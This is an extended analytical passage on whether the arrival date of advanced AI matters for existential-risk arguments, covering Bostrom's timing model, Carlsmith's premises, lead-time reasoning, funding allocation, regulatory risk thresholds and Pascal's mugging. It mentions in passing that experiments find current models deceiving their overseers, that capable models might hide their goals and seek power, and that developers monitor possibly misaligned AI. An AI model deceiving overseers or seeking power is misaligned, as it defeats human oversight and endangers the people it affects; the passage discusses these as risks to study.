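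New technologies pose a bigger risk. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, unforeseen human-made risks another 1 in 30, and other human-made risks 1 in 50. McAleese combines these into a risk of about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. A superintelligence might protect humanity from these dangers, but the later it arrives, the longer humanity must face them without its help.

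McAleese therefore concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with everything else, but that haste might reduce it if the other risks are larger or growing. McAleese would prefer to change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing down dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones. That would leave more time for alignment without exposing humanity to every other new technology first. But it would require a great deal of international cooperation, which a war or a worsening climate could make much harder.

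Whether to wait another year depends on how much each risk would change during that year, not on the similar totals of 8% and 10%. Spread evenly over a century, the 8% adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year, while McAleese expects the risk from AI to fall by a whole point. Even if humanity faced the entire 8% within a single decade, it would add only about 0.8 points a year, still less than that reduction. McAleese says another year's delay might still help because AI is probably the largest of the step risks, but advises against delays of hundreds of years.

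We can work out the break-even point more exactly. If AI has a 50% chance of going well now and a 51% chance next year, and *h* is the chance that something else destroys humanity's potential in the meantime, waiting is better when

(1 − *h*) × 51% > 50%.

This holds for any *h* below about 2%. The limit is higher than McAleese's figure of about 1% because a catastrophe during the wait would deprive humanity of only a 51% chance of success, not a certain success. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that uses the same logic, in which the best time to build superintelligence is when the proportional rate of improvement in safety equals the yearly background risk.

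With Ord's figures for the other risks, waiting a year would still reduce overall risk if alignment research were one-twentieth as effective as McAleese assumes. The argument's main weakness is that the one-point improvement counts only the benefits of research, although McAleese discusses overhangs and races. If cheap hardware and new developers add more danger each year than research removes, waiting increases the overall risk even if humanity faces no other threats.

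### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom also assumes that safety work makes AI less dangerous over time, yet he usually recommends waiting a few years at most. This is mainly because he considers only the interests of people who are alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette.

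In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old is today, which raises this to 1,400 years, while a failure would kill everyone at once. If *x* is the chance of failure, building superintelligence immediately is better than never building it when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%.

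Waiting is a third option. Bostrom assumes that the chance of failure falls by the same proportion each year, from a starting value of *p*₀. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1 in 40), *m*₁ is the rate after a success (1 in 1,400) and *k* is the continuous rate at which the chance of failure falls, people gain the most expected years of life by waiting

*t* = (1/*k*) × ln[*p*₀(*k* + *m*₀) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

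years. If the result is negative, they should not wait at all. For an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk when the wait ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

(A 10% fall means from 50% to 45%, then to 40.5%, and so on.) The longest waits make sense when research achieves a moderate amount. If it achieves very little, people die while waiting for almost no benefit, and if it achieves a lot, most of the benefit comes soon.

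Bostrom tests how several changes to the model affect the best time to wait before superintelligence. Caring less about the distant future lengthens the wait, unless life after superintelligence would be so much better that impatient people want it sooner. Being less willing to gamble with one's life also lengthens it. Giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens it, because old and sick people have the least to lose. If ageing could be treated without superintelligence, a delay of decades could be worthwhile.

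All these results concern extinction and length of life. Disempowerment that left people alive and healthy would hardly count as a loss in the basic model, although it is what Carlsmith and Dung worry about. Bostrom also leaves out the interests of future generations. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to work out which timing minimizes existential risk, but left this for future work that "might never get done".

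For a rough estimate, we can keep his assumption about safety progress but replace the death rate with Ord's figures for other existential risks, about 0.09% a year. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait grows from 9 years to 39, and the risk at the end of the wait drops from 19% to under 1%. The assumed danger of AI at each date is the same in both calculations. The best waits differ so much because the first is chosen to prolong the lives of existing people and the second to protect humanity's long-term future.

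In a 2026 blog post, the mathematician Olle Häggström classes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he considers "abhorrent" under present circumstances. Bostrom does favour speed in many of his scenarios, but mostly before anyone has built AGI. He expects safety research to be most productive just afterwards, when researchers can examine the real system and perhaps use it to help them. Progress might be very fast for weeks or months and fairly fast for another year, then slow down as researchers run out of problems they can readily solve. Under the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", he therefore recommends moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing, typically for months or a few years, before deploying it widely.

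If he is right, the calendar year matters less than the interval between building the system and deploying it. AI finished in 2035 and studied for two years might be safer than AI finished in 2045 and deployed the same day. But competition could easily remove this interval. A developer can pause only for as long as it stays ahead of its rivals, and Bostrom says that the current leader, whoever it is, is only months ahead. Rushing to AGI in order to pause afterwards could backfire if the rush creates a race in which nobody dares to pause.

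Like McAleese, Bostrom assumes that later AI is safer rather than showing it. His models calculate how much waiting that assumption justifies, and he does not claim that they support any particular policy.

### What present AI can tell us about later AI

The arrival date can also affect our estimate of the conditional risk, because present evidence is more relevant to AI that arrives soon. Carlsmith mentions this effect only in passing. If AI capable of disempowering humanity arrives within a few years, its developers will probably use methods similar to today's, so we can learn a lot about it from experiments on current models. Developers two centuries from now may use methods that nobody has thought of yet.

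Suppose we start with a 50% probability that the AI will be hard to align. Experiments then find that current models deceive their overseers, and we judge this result four times as likely if current methods produce AI that is hard to align as if they do not. For AI built with current methods, the probability rises to 80%. For AI built in some unrelated way, it stays at 50%. Now compare two forecasts:

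- If the AI is coming soon, there might be a 90% chance that its developers will use current methods. The probability that it will be hard to align is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%.
- If it is coming late, the chance that they will use current methods might be only 25%. The probability is then 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 50% = 57.5%.

If AI is coming soon, the same experiments therefore give stronger support to Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones. An early date can raise the total risk in two ways, by making AI more likely to arrive and by strengthening the evidence for later premises. Anyone who removes the date from the argument should check how much of the support for those premises depended on it.

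If the experiments had been equally reassuring, the probability that the AI will be hard to align would have fallen to 23% for early AI but only to 42.5% for late AI. Reassuring and worrying evidence both count for more if the AI arrives early. Even then, current models may be poor guides to much more capable ones, which might be better at hiding their goals.

Carlsmith's remark applies to present conditions as well as present systems. If AI is near, we already know roughly which companies and governments will be in charge of it and can judge how careful they are, which nobody can do for the governments of 2200. This is why Rendall and colleagues can draw on current American policy and Chinese behaviour.

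Some reasons for worry don't depend on evidence from existing models. Carlsmith's central hypothesis is that capable AI systems that plan strategically will tend to seek power because power helps them pursue their objectives, whatever those are. This could hold for AI however and whenever it is built. Without a near date, the argument has to rely more on general claims like this, which are harder to test than claims about how an existing model behaves.

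## Must dangerous AI be near for action to be urgent?

Someone can believe that AI will be dangerous whenever people build it and still think that nobody needs to act yet. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, took roughly this view in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016, using a survey to respond to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* summarizes the survey, which asked only when we will achieve superintelligence. The AAAI, a professional association, sent it to 193 of its fellows, researchers with long records of important work in AI, and 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". On that reading, 92.5% of the respondents expected no superintelligence in the foreseeable future, and he concluded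 that few experts thought AI was a threat to humanity.

Six weeks later, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the survey had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's inference implied that he was not worried. Bostrom, by contrast, had asked leading AI researchers about the effects of human-level AI. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that the effects would be bad on balance or catastrophic.

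Dafoe and Russell's main objection was that a risk need not be imminent to deserve attention now. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close, or on anyone being able to predict its date. They said that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. The comparison shows that being far off is not in itself a reason to wait to address a risk, though it doesn't show that AI would take decades to make safe, as the world's energy supply would.

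The two sides were closer than their headlines suggest. Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about over 50 or 100 years or more, so he accepted that there might be a risk and denied only that it was urgent. But his survey couldn't establish that the risk wasn't urgent, because a respondent who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would naturally have chosen the more likely answer, "more than 25 years".

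### Mars and the asteroid

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known comparison on Etzioni's side. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonize Mars in a few hundred years and find it crowded and polluted, he argued, but nobody can usefully work on that today. Fortune (2016) quoted a shorter version, along with Ng's comment that he didn't object to committees studying the question but didn't want to be on one.

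Russell answered him in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, writing that the right time to worry about a problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will occur. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, we would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because we could not say beforehand how long the work would take. Russell also thought the Mars comparison made the danger seem far-fetched, since nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies and governments are spending huge sums on building more capable AI. He preferred to compare AI development to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived.

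The asteroid analogy answers Ng's claim that the problem is far away, but Ng had also said he did not know how to work on it productively. Engineers who want to deflect an asteroid know its path, can estimate its mass and understand the physics. The computer scientist Michael Littman thought AI safety researchers had nothing comparable. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of such objections, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote his remark that designing specific safeguards against AGI was like trying to engineer airbags before anyone had thought of cars. They reply that people already use AI and that researchers have published much work on making it safe. This reply is much stronger now than it would have been in 2015, because researchers can run experiments on models that plan and deceive, but it still assumes that dangerous AI will resemble those models.

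### Time left and lead time

Russell's test replaces "Is it near?" with "Is the time left shorter than the time we need?" The time needed to prepare adequate safeguards, counted from the start of the work, is their lead time. Suppose the lead time is *L* years, people start work in *s* years and dangerous AI arrives in *a* years. The safeguards are ready in time if

*s* + *L* ≤ *a*.

Dangerous AI doesn't have to be near for action to be urgent, because urgency also depends on how long safeguards take to develop. If dangerous AI will arrive in 40 years and safeguards take 40 years, work has to start today. If it will arrive in five years and safeguards take six months, work can wait four and a half years.

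Etzioni's horizon passes this test only if the lead time is short. Someone who plans to start when superintelligence is 25 years away will be too late if safeguards take 30 years. They would also need to recognize when it was 25 years away, which is hard when forecasts differ by decades.

In practice we have a spread of possible arrival dates. Take a case in which safeguards need 15 years of work, and compare starting now with starting in ten years:

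| Dangerous AI arrives | Probability | Start now (ready in year 15) | Start in ten years (ready in year 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 years | 10% | Too late | Too late |
| In 15 to 25 years | 20% | In time | Too late |
| After 25 years | 70% | In time | In time |
| Chance of being in time | | 90% | 70% |

Waiting ten years lowers the chance that the safeguards will be ready in time by 20 percentage points, which is the probability that AI arrives between 15 and 25 years from now. Waiting makes a difference only in that period, because the safeguards will be late anyway if AI arrives sooner and ready anyway if it arrives later. In general, if safeguards take *L* years to prepare, waiting *s* years lowers the chance of having them in time by the probability that AI arrives between year *L* and year *L* + *s*.

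So in this example, work is urgent even though AI will probably not arrive for more than 25 years. It would be just as urgent if we learned that AI could not arrive in the next 15 years and moved that 10% probability to the years after 25. Starting now would then certainly be in time, while starting in ten years would still have a 20% chance of being too late.

A very near date can even make this project less urgent. If we became 95% sure that AI would arrive within 15 years, waiting could lower the chance of having the safeguards in time by at most five percentage points, because they would almost certainly be too late even if we started now. The sensible response would be to look for safeguards that could be ready sooner.

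The lead time also determines which part of a forecast matters. If safeguards took only five years, a ten-year wait would be harmful only if AI arrived between years 5 and 15, which has at most a 10% chance here. Two people with the same forecast can therefore disagree about urgency because one thinks AI is easier to make safe.

The example treats unfinished safeguards as worthless, which is too strict for most kinds of research. Suppose instead that protection grows steadily over the 15 years, and that AI arrives in year 10 in the early cases and year 20 in the middle ones. In the early cases, starting now gives two-thirds of full protection, while starting in ten years gives none. In the middle cases, starting now gives full protection, while starting in ten years gives two-thirds. Weighted by likelihood, waiting reduces expected protection by 6.7 percentage points in each set of cases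 (two-thirds of 10% and a third of 20%). The early period therefore matters as much as the middle one, though it is only half as likely.

### Reasons to wait

These calculations assume that work done now is as valuable as work done later. Ng and Littman doubted this, and Toby Ord, who takes existential risk far more seriously than they did, partly agreed with them. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord called the problem nearsightedness and gave the example of a researcher who spends ten years working on making self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the greatest risk, that a different part of AI mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more. She could have avoided wasting her effort by waiting until she knew more. Ord found it plausible that specific research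 done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn that premature regulation of a new technology often reduces its benefits without a matching reduction in harm. They cite the deregulation of American airlines, which brought large economic gains without making flying less safe. For most risks, they recommend releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems and correcting those that occur. They make an exception for harms so severe that waiting for one to occur before acting would be unacceptable. During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule this out by calculation before testing a bomb.

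Resources can also grow while people wait. Ord points out that money invested at a few percent a year buys twice as much work after two or three decades. Recruiting can increase resources much faster for a time, and he thinks an early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* reports that funding in the effective altruism movement grew by about 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. Despite that growth, the paper's subtitle says funders should probably spend more now. But savings can also disappear. One funder the paper names, the FTX Foundation, was backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in 2022.

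We can add the benefits of waiting to the earlier example, leaving aside whether AI that arrives later would be safer in itself. Safeguards begun now would be ready in time in 90% of cases, and those begun in ten years in 70%. Waiting is therefore better only if the later safeguards are more than about 1.29 times as likely to work (90 ÷ 70). If safeguards begun now have a 50% chance of working, those begun in ten years need a chance of more than about 64%. Ten more years of experience with AI could easily make that much difference, so long lead times and a 20% chance of arrival in the middle period don't by themselves show that we should start now.

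But waiting gives people better information only if somebody collects it. Much of what researchers know about how AI misbehaves comes from safety research, which would not exist if everyone had waited. People who start now can also change their plans as they learn more. The comparison with a ten-year wait is fairest for projects that are hard to revise, such as a treaty or a large investment in one technical method.

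### What to do early

Ord concluded from these considerations that different kinds of work belong at different times. Three kinds gain from an early start:

- Course setting, or finding out which problems matter and moving effort towards them. A correction is worth more if people make it before they have gone far in the wrong direction.
- Self-improvement, such as education, better organization and political influence. People who acquire these early have longer to use them.
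- Growth, such as raising money and recruiting others, who may then recruit more people themselves.

Raising money, training people and building influence depend less on predicting the danger correctly, because all three remain useful if the danger differs from what anyone expected. Research on a specific risk is usually better left until people understand the risk more clearly.

The exception is work that has to happen in sequence, which Ord calls serial depth. If safety research needs ten stages that each take a year and depend on the one before, it will take ten years even with a thousand researchers. Growth can therefore shorten only the part of the lead time spent on work that people can divide among themselves. Ord was least sure about this point. The business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years early, and nobody could say how long the sequence was for AI.

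He also allowed for some early research on specific risks. This research can show whether a risk is credible, attract academics to the subject and keep a movement from becoming too abstract to hold anyone's interest. In each case, it is valuable mostly because it improves or increases later work.

When Ord wrote this, a survey of experts had given median dates of 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, so he thought most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Even with that much time, he advised starting straight away, but by preparing people and institutions to do technical research well rather than by doing the research itself. This answers Ng better than the asteroid comparison does, because even if nobody in 2015 knew how to make advanced AI safe, it was possible to train the people who would later find out.

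### Working for early and late dates at once

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague of Ord's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought this advice gave too little weight to uncertainty about when AI will arrive. If it arrives early, only people working now can help make it safe, whereas many more will have had the chance if it arrives late. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), he therefore argued for more direct research on AI safety in the short term.

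He compared work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now ("later"). When people have little idea how hard a problem is, he assumed, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to their chance of solving it. An extra year of work is then worth less the more work others will do. The value of soon work relative to later work is the product of three ratios:

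- how likely AI is to arrive soon rather than later,
- how relevant present work is to AI that arrives soon rather than later,
- how much work the later problem will receive in total, compared with the soon one.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the institute and used the medians:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

In one estimate, AI was less than a quarter as likely to arrive soon as to arrive later, but extra work aimed at early arrival was still about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at later arrival, mainly because the later problem would receive ten times as much work.

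This calculation leaves out the benefit Ord had emphasized, that present work can attract more people. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that this effect is very strong, and work aimed at later AI came out about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth lay between the two models. The estimates are also extremely loose. Multiplying the lowest figure anyone gave for each ratio gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt's more modest conclusion, that both kinds of work deserve serious attention, is easier to defend than any exact division between them.

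Ord now also starts from uncertainty about the date. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He argues that nobody should wait for this uncertainty to go away, because it probably won't until the AI is almost here, when only crude responses will be possible. A mayor told that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it will stay quiet just because experts also consider that credible.

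Ord applies the lead-time test to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will come before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If he waited seven years to start, the book would have its effect in about 2038, his median date, and would keep only 50%. The chance of AI arriving in the next five years is the same in both cases, so the loss from waiting comes from the chance that it arrives in the seven years after that.

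Ord recommends that governments and academics do more to prepare for early arrival, but thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, a podcast host, he agreed that work aimed at early dates has special advantages because it is more concrete and fewer people do it, but he still wanted a balance between that work and longer projects.

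A company that builds AI faces the same uncertainty when deciding what precautions to take with its own systems. Shah and colleagues list "uncertain timelines" among the five assumptions behind Google DeepMind's approach. They review forecasts that span many decades and note how wrong earlier ones were. In 1960, for example, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. Shah and colleagues don't commit to a date, but they find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030.

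They conclude from this that a developer needs an "anytime" approach, meaning safeguards that it could put in place quickly whenever they became necessary. The paper therefore focuses on methods that fit into the way companies train AI today, such as using AI to help people supervise other AI, and monitoring AI that might be misaligned. It leaves out more fundamental research, which might make AI safer but could take many years to produce results.

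The case for quick methods still requires that dangerous AI could arrive soon, though not that it will. If Shah and colleagues were sure that AI would not become dangerous before 2100, they would have little reason to favour such methods. Suppose that quick safeguards are available immediately and remove half of the danger, while thorough ones take 15 years and remove 90%. If dangerous AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years, the thorough safeguards remove 81% of the danger on average, so they are better if we can pursue only one kind. If that chance is 60%, they remove only 36%, and the quick ones are better. Pursuing both would give us some protection whenever dangerous AI arrived. Quick methods should not replace thorough ones, though. If every developer put off fundamental research each year because AI might arrive soon, the work with the longest lead time would never begin.

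Shah and colleagues also postpone work on some dangers, including those specific to superintelligence, because they expect more evidence about the relevant abilities before these dangers appear. This is safe only if the evidence comes early enough to leave time to do the work. They assume that AI's abilities will grow without large jumps, but they also think progress could speed up so much that people would have very little time to react. They propose using AI to speed up safety research as well, so that the work takes less time as the warning period shrinks. They acknowledge that it is uncertain whether both would shorten equally.

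Neither Ord nor Shah and colleagues need to believe that dangerous AI is probably close. To show that work on a safeguard is urgent, they need an estimate of how long the safeguard will take, a range of arrival dates for AI that leaves a substantial chance of a delayed safeguard coming too late, and some reason to think that work done now will be useful. Ng's case for waiting requires a more confident forecast. If AI is certain to be hundreds of years away and safeguards take 15 years, he is right that waiting another ten loses almost nothing. But he told Splinter that he did not know whether AI would take hundreds of years or thousands, and to justify waiting he would have had to be confident that it would not arrive within thirty.

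## Is a small chance of early arrival enough?

Ng's opponents only had to argue that there was a fair chance of early arrival, not that it would happen. Arguments about disempowerment can similarly reach a "will" conclusion, that AI will disempower humanity by some date, or a "might" conclusion, that the chance of this is too high to ignore.

Dung argues that AI will disempower humanity, not just that it might, so the argument needs its strong sense of "capable". But Dung also invites readers to give each premise a probability, and the reason Dung gives for acting is that disempowerment is more probable than many had thought. The weaker conclusion that AI might disempower humanity is enough to support that reason.

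The two conclusions require very different probabilities for the premises. If Dung's five premises are equally probable, each given the ones before it, each needs a probability of about 87% to make the conclusion more likely than not, but only 40% to give a 1% chance of disempowerment. If the first premise, that humanity will be able to build such AI by 2100, has only a 10% chance, disempowerment by Dung's route has at most a 10% chance, however probable the other premises are. The argument then can't establish that AI will disempower humanity by 2100. But if the other four premises have a 56% chance each, the chance of disempowerment by this route is still about 1%.

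Chalmers's practical advice required only that a singularity might happen. In 2010 he gave human-level AI a better than even chance of arriving before 2100, but he wrote that "even a small chance" of a singularity would make it worth thinking about how to influence the outcome. Two years later he wrote that if there is a 1% chance of a singularity within the next century, at least a hundred people or so should be thinking hard about it now. He pointed out that nobody can judge whether such thinking will help until some people have done a lot of it.

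This argument is convincing partly because he asks for so little. It also works even if the singularity isn't dangerous, since people might want to influence a good outcome too. A 1% chance of a singularity would be a much weaker reason for something costly, such as a ban on AI research.

### Ten percent in twenty years

Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, used a small chance of early arrival to justify a larger commitment. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He defined this as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also put the chance at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or more.

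These figures are estimates, and Karnofsky did not say that 9% would have been too low to act on. But he wrote in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years were negligible, AI risk would still be one of the foundation's focus areas, but not such a high priority. He considered 20 years "urgent" for a philanthropist because philanthropy often works by slowly building organizations and fields of research. A near date also made him less worried that AI would change too much for present technical work to be useful.

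Karnofsky gave little weight to surveys of experts, although the one he thought most useful implied a 10% chance of human-level AI within 20 years. He suspected the respondents had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei (now head of the AI company Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were listing the main unsolved problems in AI. The list didn't seem especially long, and none of the problems clearly needed decades of trial and error. He acknowledged that the three were his friends and not a representative sample.

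The 10% is the chance that transformative AI arrives, and he expected its effects to be mostly good. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely, though perhaps likely enough to matter given the stakes. His case for acting therefore needed estimates of both the danger and the date.

### A small chance of what?

In Carlsmith's argument, the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how dangerous APS systems are estimated to be. Suppose they have a 10% chance of arriving by 2070, which is lower than the evidence of late 2026 suggests. The risk is then 0.8% with Carlsmith's figures for the other premises, but about 3 in 100 million with Thorstad's. Even if APS systems were certain to arrive by 2070, Thorstad's figures would give a risk of only about 3 in 10 million.

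A non-negligible chance of early arrival is therefore not enough. The probability that all the premises are true must also be non-negligible, and a critic can argue that it is tiny without discussing dates. Thorstad (2026) does this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* by questioning the claim that AI will try to disempower humanity. Its defenders usually appeal to "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad argues that they need a strong version of this idea, and that none of the leading defences establishes it.

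But to share Thorstad's total, a reader has to be almost certain that Thorstad is right. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that Thorstad's figures are correct and a 10% chance that Carlsmith's are. With a 10% chance of arrival, the risk is

10% × (90% × 0.00003% + 10% × 7.9%) = 0.08%.

This is about 1 in 1,300, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that Carlsmith is right. Someone who finds Thorstad's objections persuasive but not conclusive can't dismiss the risk as 3 in 100 million.

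### What regulators tolerate

Whether 0.8% is negligible depends on the standard we apply. Regulators have set such standards for other dangerous technologies, usually as a yearly risk of death to one person. Britain's Health and Safety Executive published its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for nuclear power plants in 1986. To compare these standards with the AI figures, we can spread the AI risk evenly over the 49 years from Carlsmith's 2021 report to 2070 and assume that disempowerment would kill everyone.

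| Yearly risk of death to one person | Probability |
|---|---|
| British upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| AI: 10% arrival, Carlsmith's other figures | 1 in 6,200 |
| British upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| British level for "broadly acceptable" risk | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| US goal for sudden death from an accident at a nearby nuclear plant | about 1 in 2,000,000 |
| AI: 10% arrival, Thorstad's other figures | about 1 in 1.6 billion |

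(The US goal is 0.1% of a person's risk of sudden death from all other accidents, which comes to roughly the figure shown.)

With Carlsmith's other figures, the risk would be intolerable for the public by the British standard even if AI had only a 10% chance of arriving by 2070. It would become intolerable at an arrival probability of about 6%, and would stop being "broadly acceptable" at about 0.06%. With Thorstad's figures, the risk would be broadly acceptable even if AI were certain to arrive.

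The comparison is imperfect. Disempowerment might leave people alive, which would make the yearly risk of death lower. But limits on the risk to one person don't account for how many people would die together. The Health and Safety Executive's separate guideline for this treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. If that limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be 1 in 800 billion for eight billion deaths, and even Thorstad's figures would be about 500 times too high. The executive has never proposed extending the guideline this way, and a rule that made a risk of 1 in 1.6 billion intolerable would be hard to apply.

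### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Scaling the limit in this way is a form of expected-value reasoning, in which we multiply each outcome's value by its probability and add up the results. A 0.8% chance of eight billion deaths counts the same as 64 million certain deaths, and a chance of 3 in 100 million counts the same as 240. If we also count people who would otherwise have lived in the future, these numbers grow. With high enough stakes, any chance of early arrival would be enough.

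Many philosophers think the reasoning has gone wrong by then, and illustrate the problem with a case called Pascal's mugging. Kosonen's *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* describes a stranger who asks you for a little money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the seventh dimension. You don't believe the promise, but you can't be certain it is false. Paying has a positive expected value if the promised reward is large enough, and the stranger can promise more if it isn't.

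One solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Monton (2019) argues for this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* on the grounds that people who always maximize expected value will in some situations very probably ruin themselves for nothing. This requires a cut-off, and Kosonen lists several. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man dies on a given day. The mathematician Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768. Monton suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks the right cut-off can vary from person to person.

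A risk of 0.8% is above all three cut-offs. A risk of 3 in 100 million is below Buffon's and Condorcet's but 60 million times Monton's. If reasonable cut-offs differ this much, we can't use them to decide whether to ignore the risk that follows from Thorstad's figures.

They also depend on how we group the outcomes. Kosonen points out that an existential catastrophe from a pandemic between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055 is extremely unlikely, and so is one in any other single hour. Someone who ignored each hour separately would ignore the whole risk. The same can happen with AI:

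| Period | Share of the 0.8% risk | Above Buffon's cut-off? | Above Condorcet's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 years | 1 in 130 | Yes | Yes |
| One year | 1 in 6,200 | Yes | Yes |
| One month | 1 in 74,000 | No | Yes |
| One day | 1 in 2.3 million | No | No |

Buffon's own example has this problem. A man with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day has a 3.6% chance of dying within the year, so he shouldn't put off writing a will just because he is right not to worry today.

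The date in an argument that AI will disempower humanity determines which outcomes count towards the probability. An earlier date leaves fewer years in which disempowerment could happen, so it can lower the probability below the cut-off for ignoring a risk without making AI any safer. Anyone who uses such a cut-off therefore needs a reason for the period they apply it to. Otherwise they could dismiss the risk by looking only one year ahead at a time.

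Cut-offs have other problems. Barrington (2022) observes in *Deontological decision theory* that people who ignore risks below a threshold are indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. With Buffon's cut-off, they would see no point in reducing a risk of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 20 billion, even if it cost nothing.

Kosonen also considers "tail discounting", which ranks possible outcomes from best to worst and ignores only the improbable extremes at either end. Dividing time into hours no longer leads us to ignore a risk, and human extinction would still count if there were a large enough chance of something worse. But someone who follows this rule can end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

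Kosonen thinks the best argument for ignoring existential risk is that one person is very unlikely to make a difference to it. Suppose a researcher's career would reduce a 0.8% risk by one part in 100,000. The chance that this career prevents the catastrophe is 8 in 100 million, which Buffon and Condorcet would ignore. But if 100,000 researchers could each reduce the risk by that amount, together they could remove all of it, which wouldn't happen if each of them ignored such a small chance. Kosonen therefore argues that a sensible rule for ignoring small chances has to consider what people can achieve together. A group can have good reason to act on a 0.8% risk even if no single member is likely to make a difference.

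Karnofsky had criticized arguments that resemble Pascal's mugging, including some about AI. He thought his 10% was different because he had investigated the question, and would have given a much lower figure if his advisers had found a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems. He also believed he could tell a 10% chance from a 5% chance. For example, he gave no more than 5% to meat grown from stem cells becoming competitive with ordinary meat within 20 years. By contrast, nobody can investigate the mugger's promise well enough to tell a chance of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion.

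The evidence behind this defence is much stronger for the date than for the danger. Karnofsky based his 10% estimate for early arrival on a year of investigation, but he called his view of catastrophic accidents a rough impression that he might well change within a year.

### Precaution

The precautionary principle would avoid only some of these calculations. Vredenburgh's (2025) reply to Cappelen and colleagues, *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, gives a rough version that forbids policies that have "a suitable likelihood of a very serious harm". We could apply it without estimating how bad disempowerment would be or how much good AI will do, but we would still need to decide what likelihood is suitable. Vredenburgh argues that we would also need to decide which choices to judge together.

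Suppose the principle forbids any risk of catastrophe above 0.1%, and that AI advances in 1,000 small steps that each add a risk of 1 in 100,000. Each step is far below the limit and may bring better medicine or public services, but together the steps carry a risk of about 1%. The principle permits every step if politicians judge them one at a time, and forbids the series if they judge it as a whole. Vredenburgh finds nothing in the principle that settles which way they should judge, and expects cultural and other factors to determine how far ahead they look. She is pessimistic because of politicians' record on climate change.

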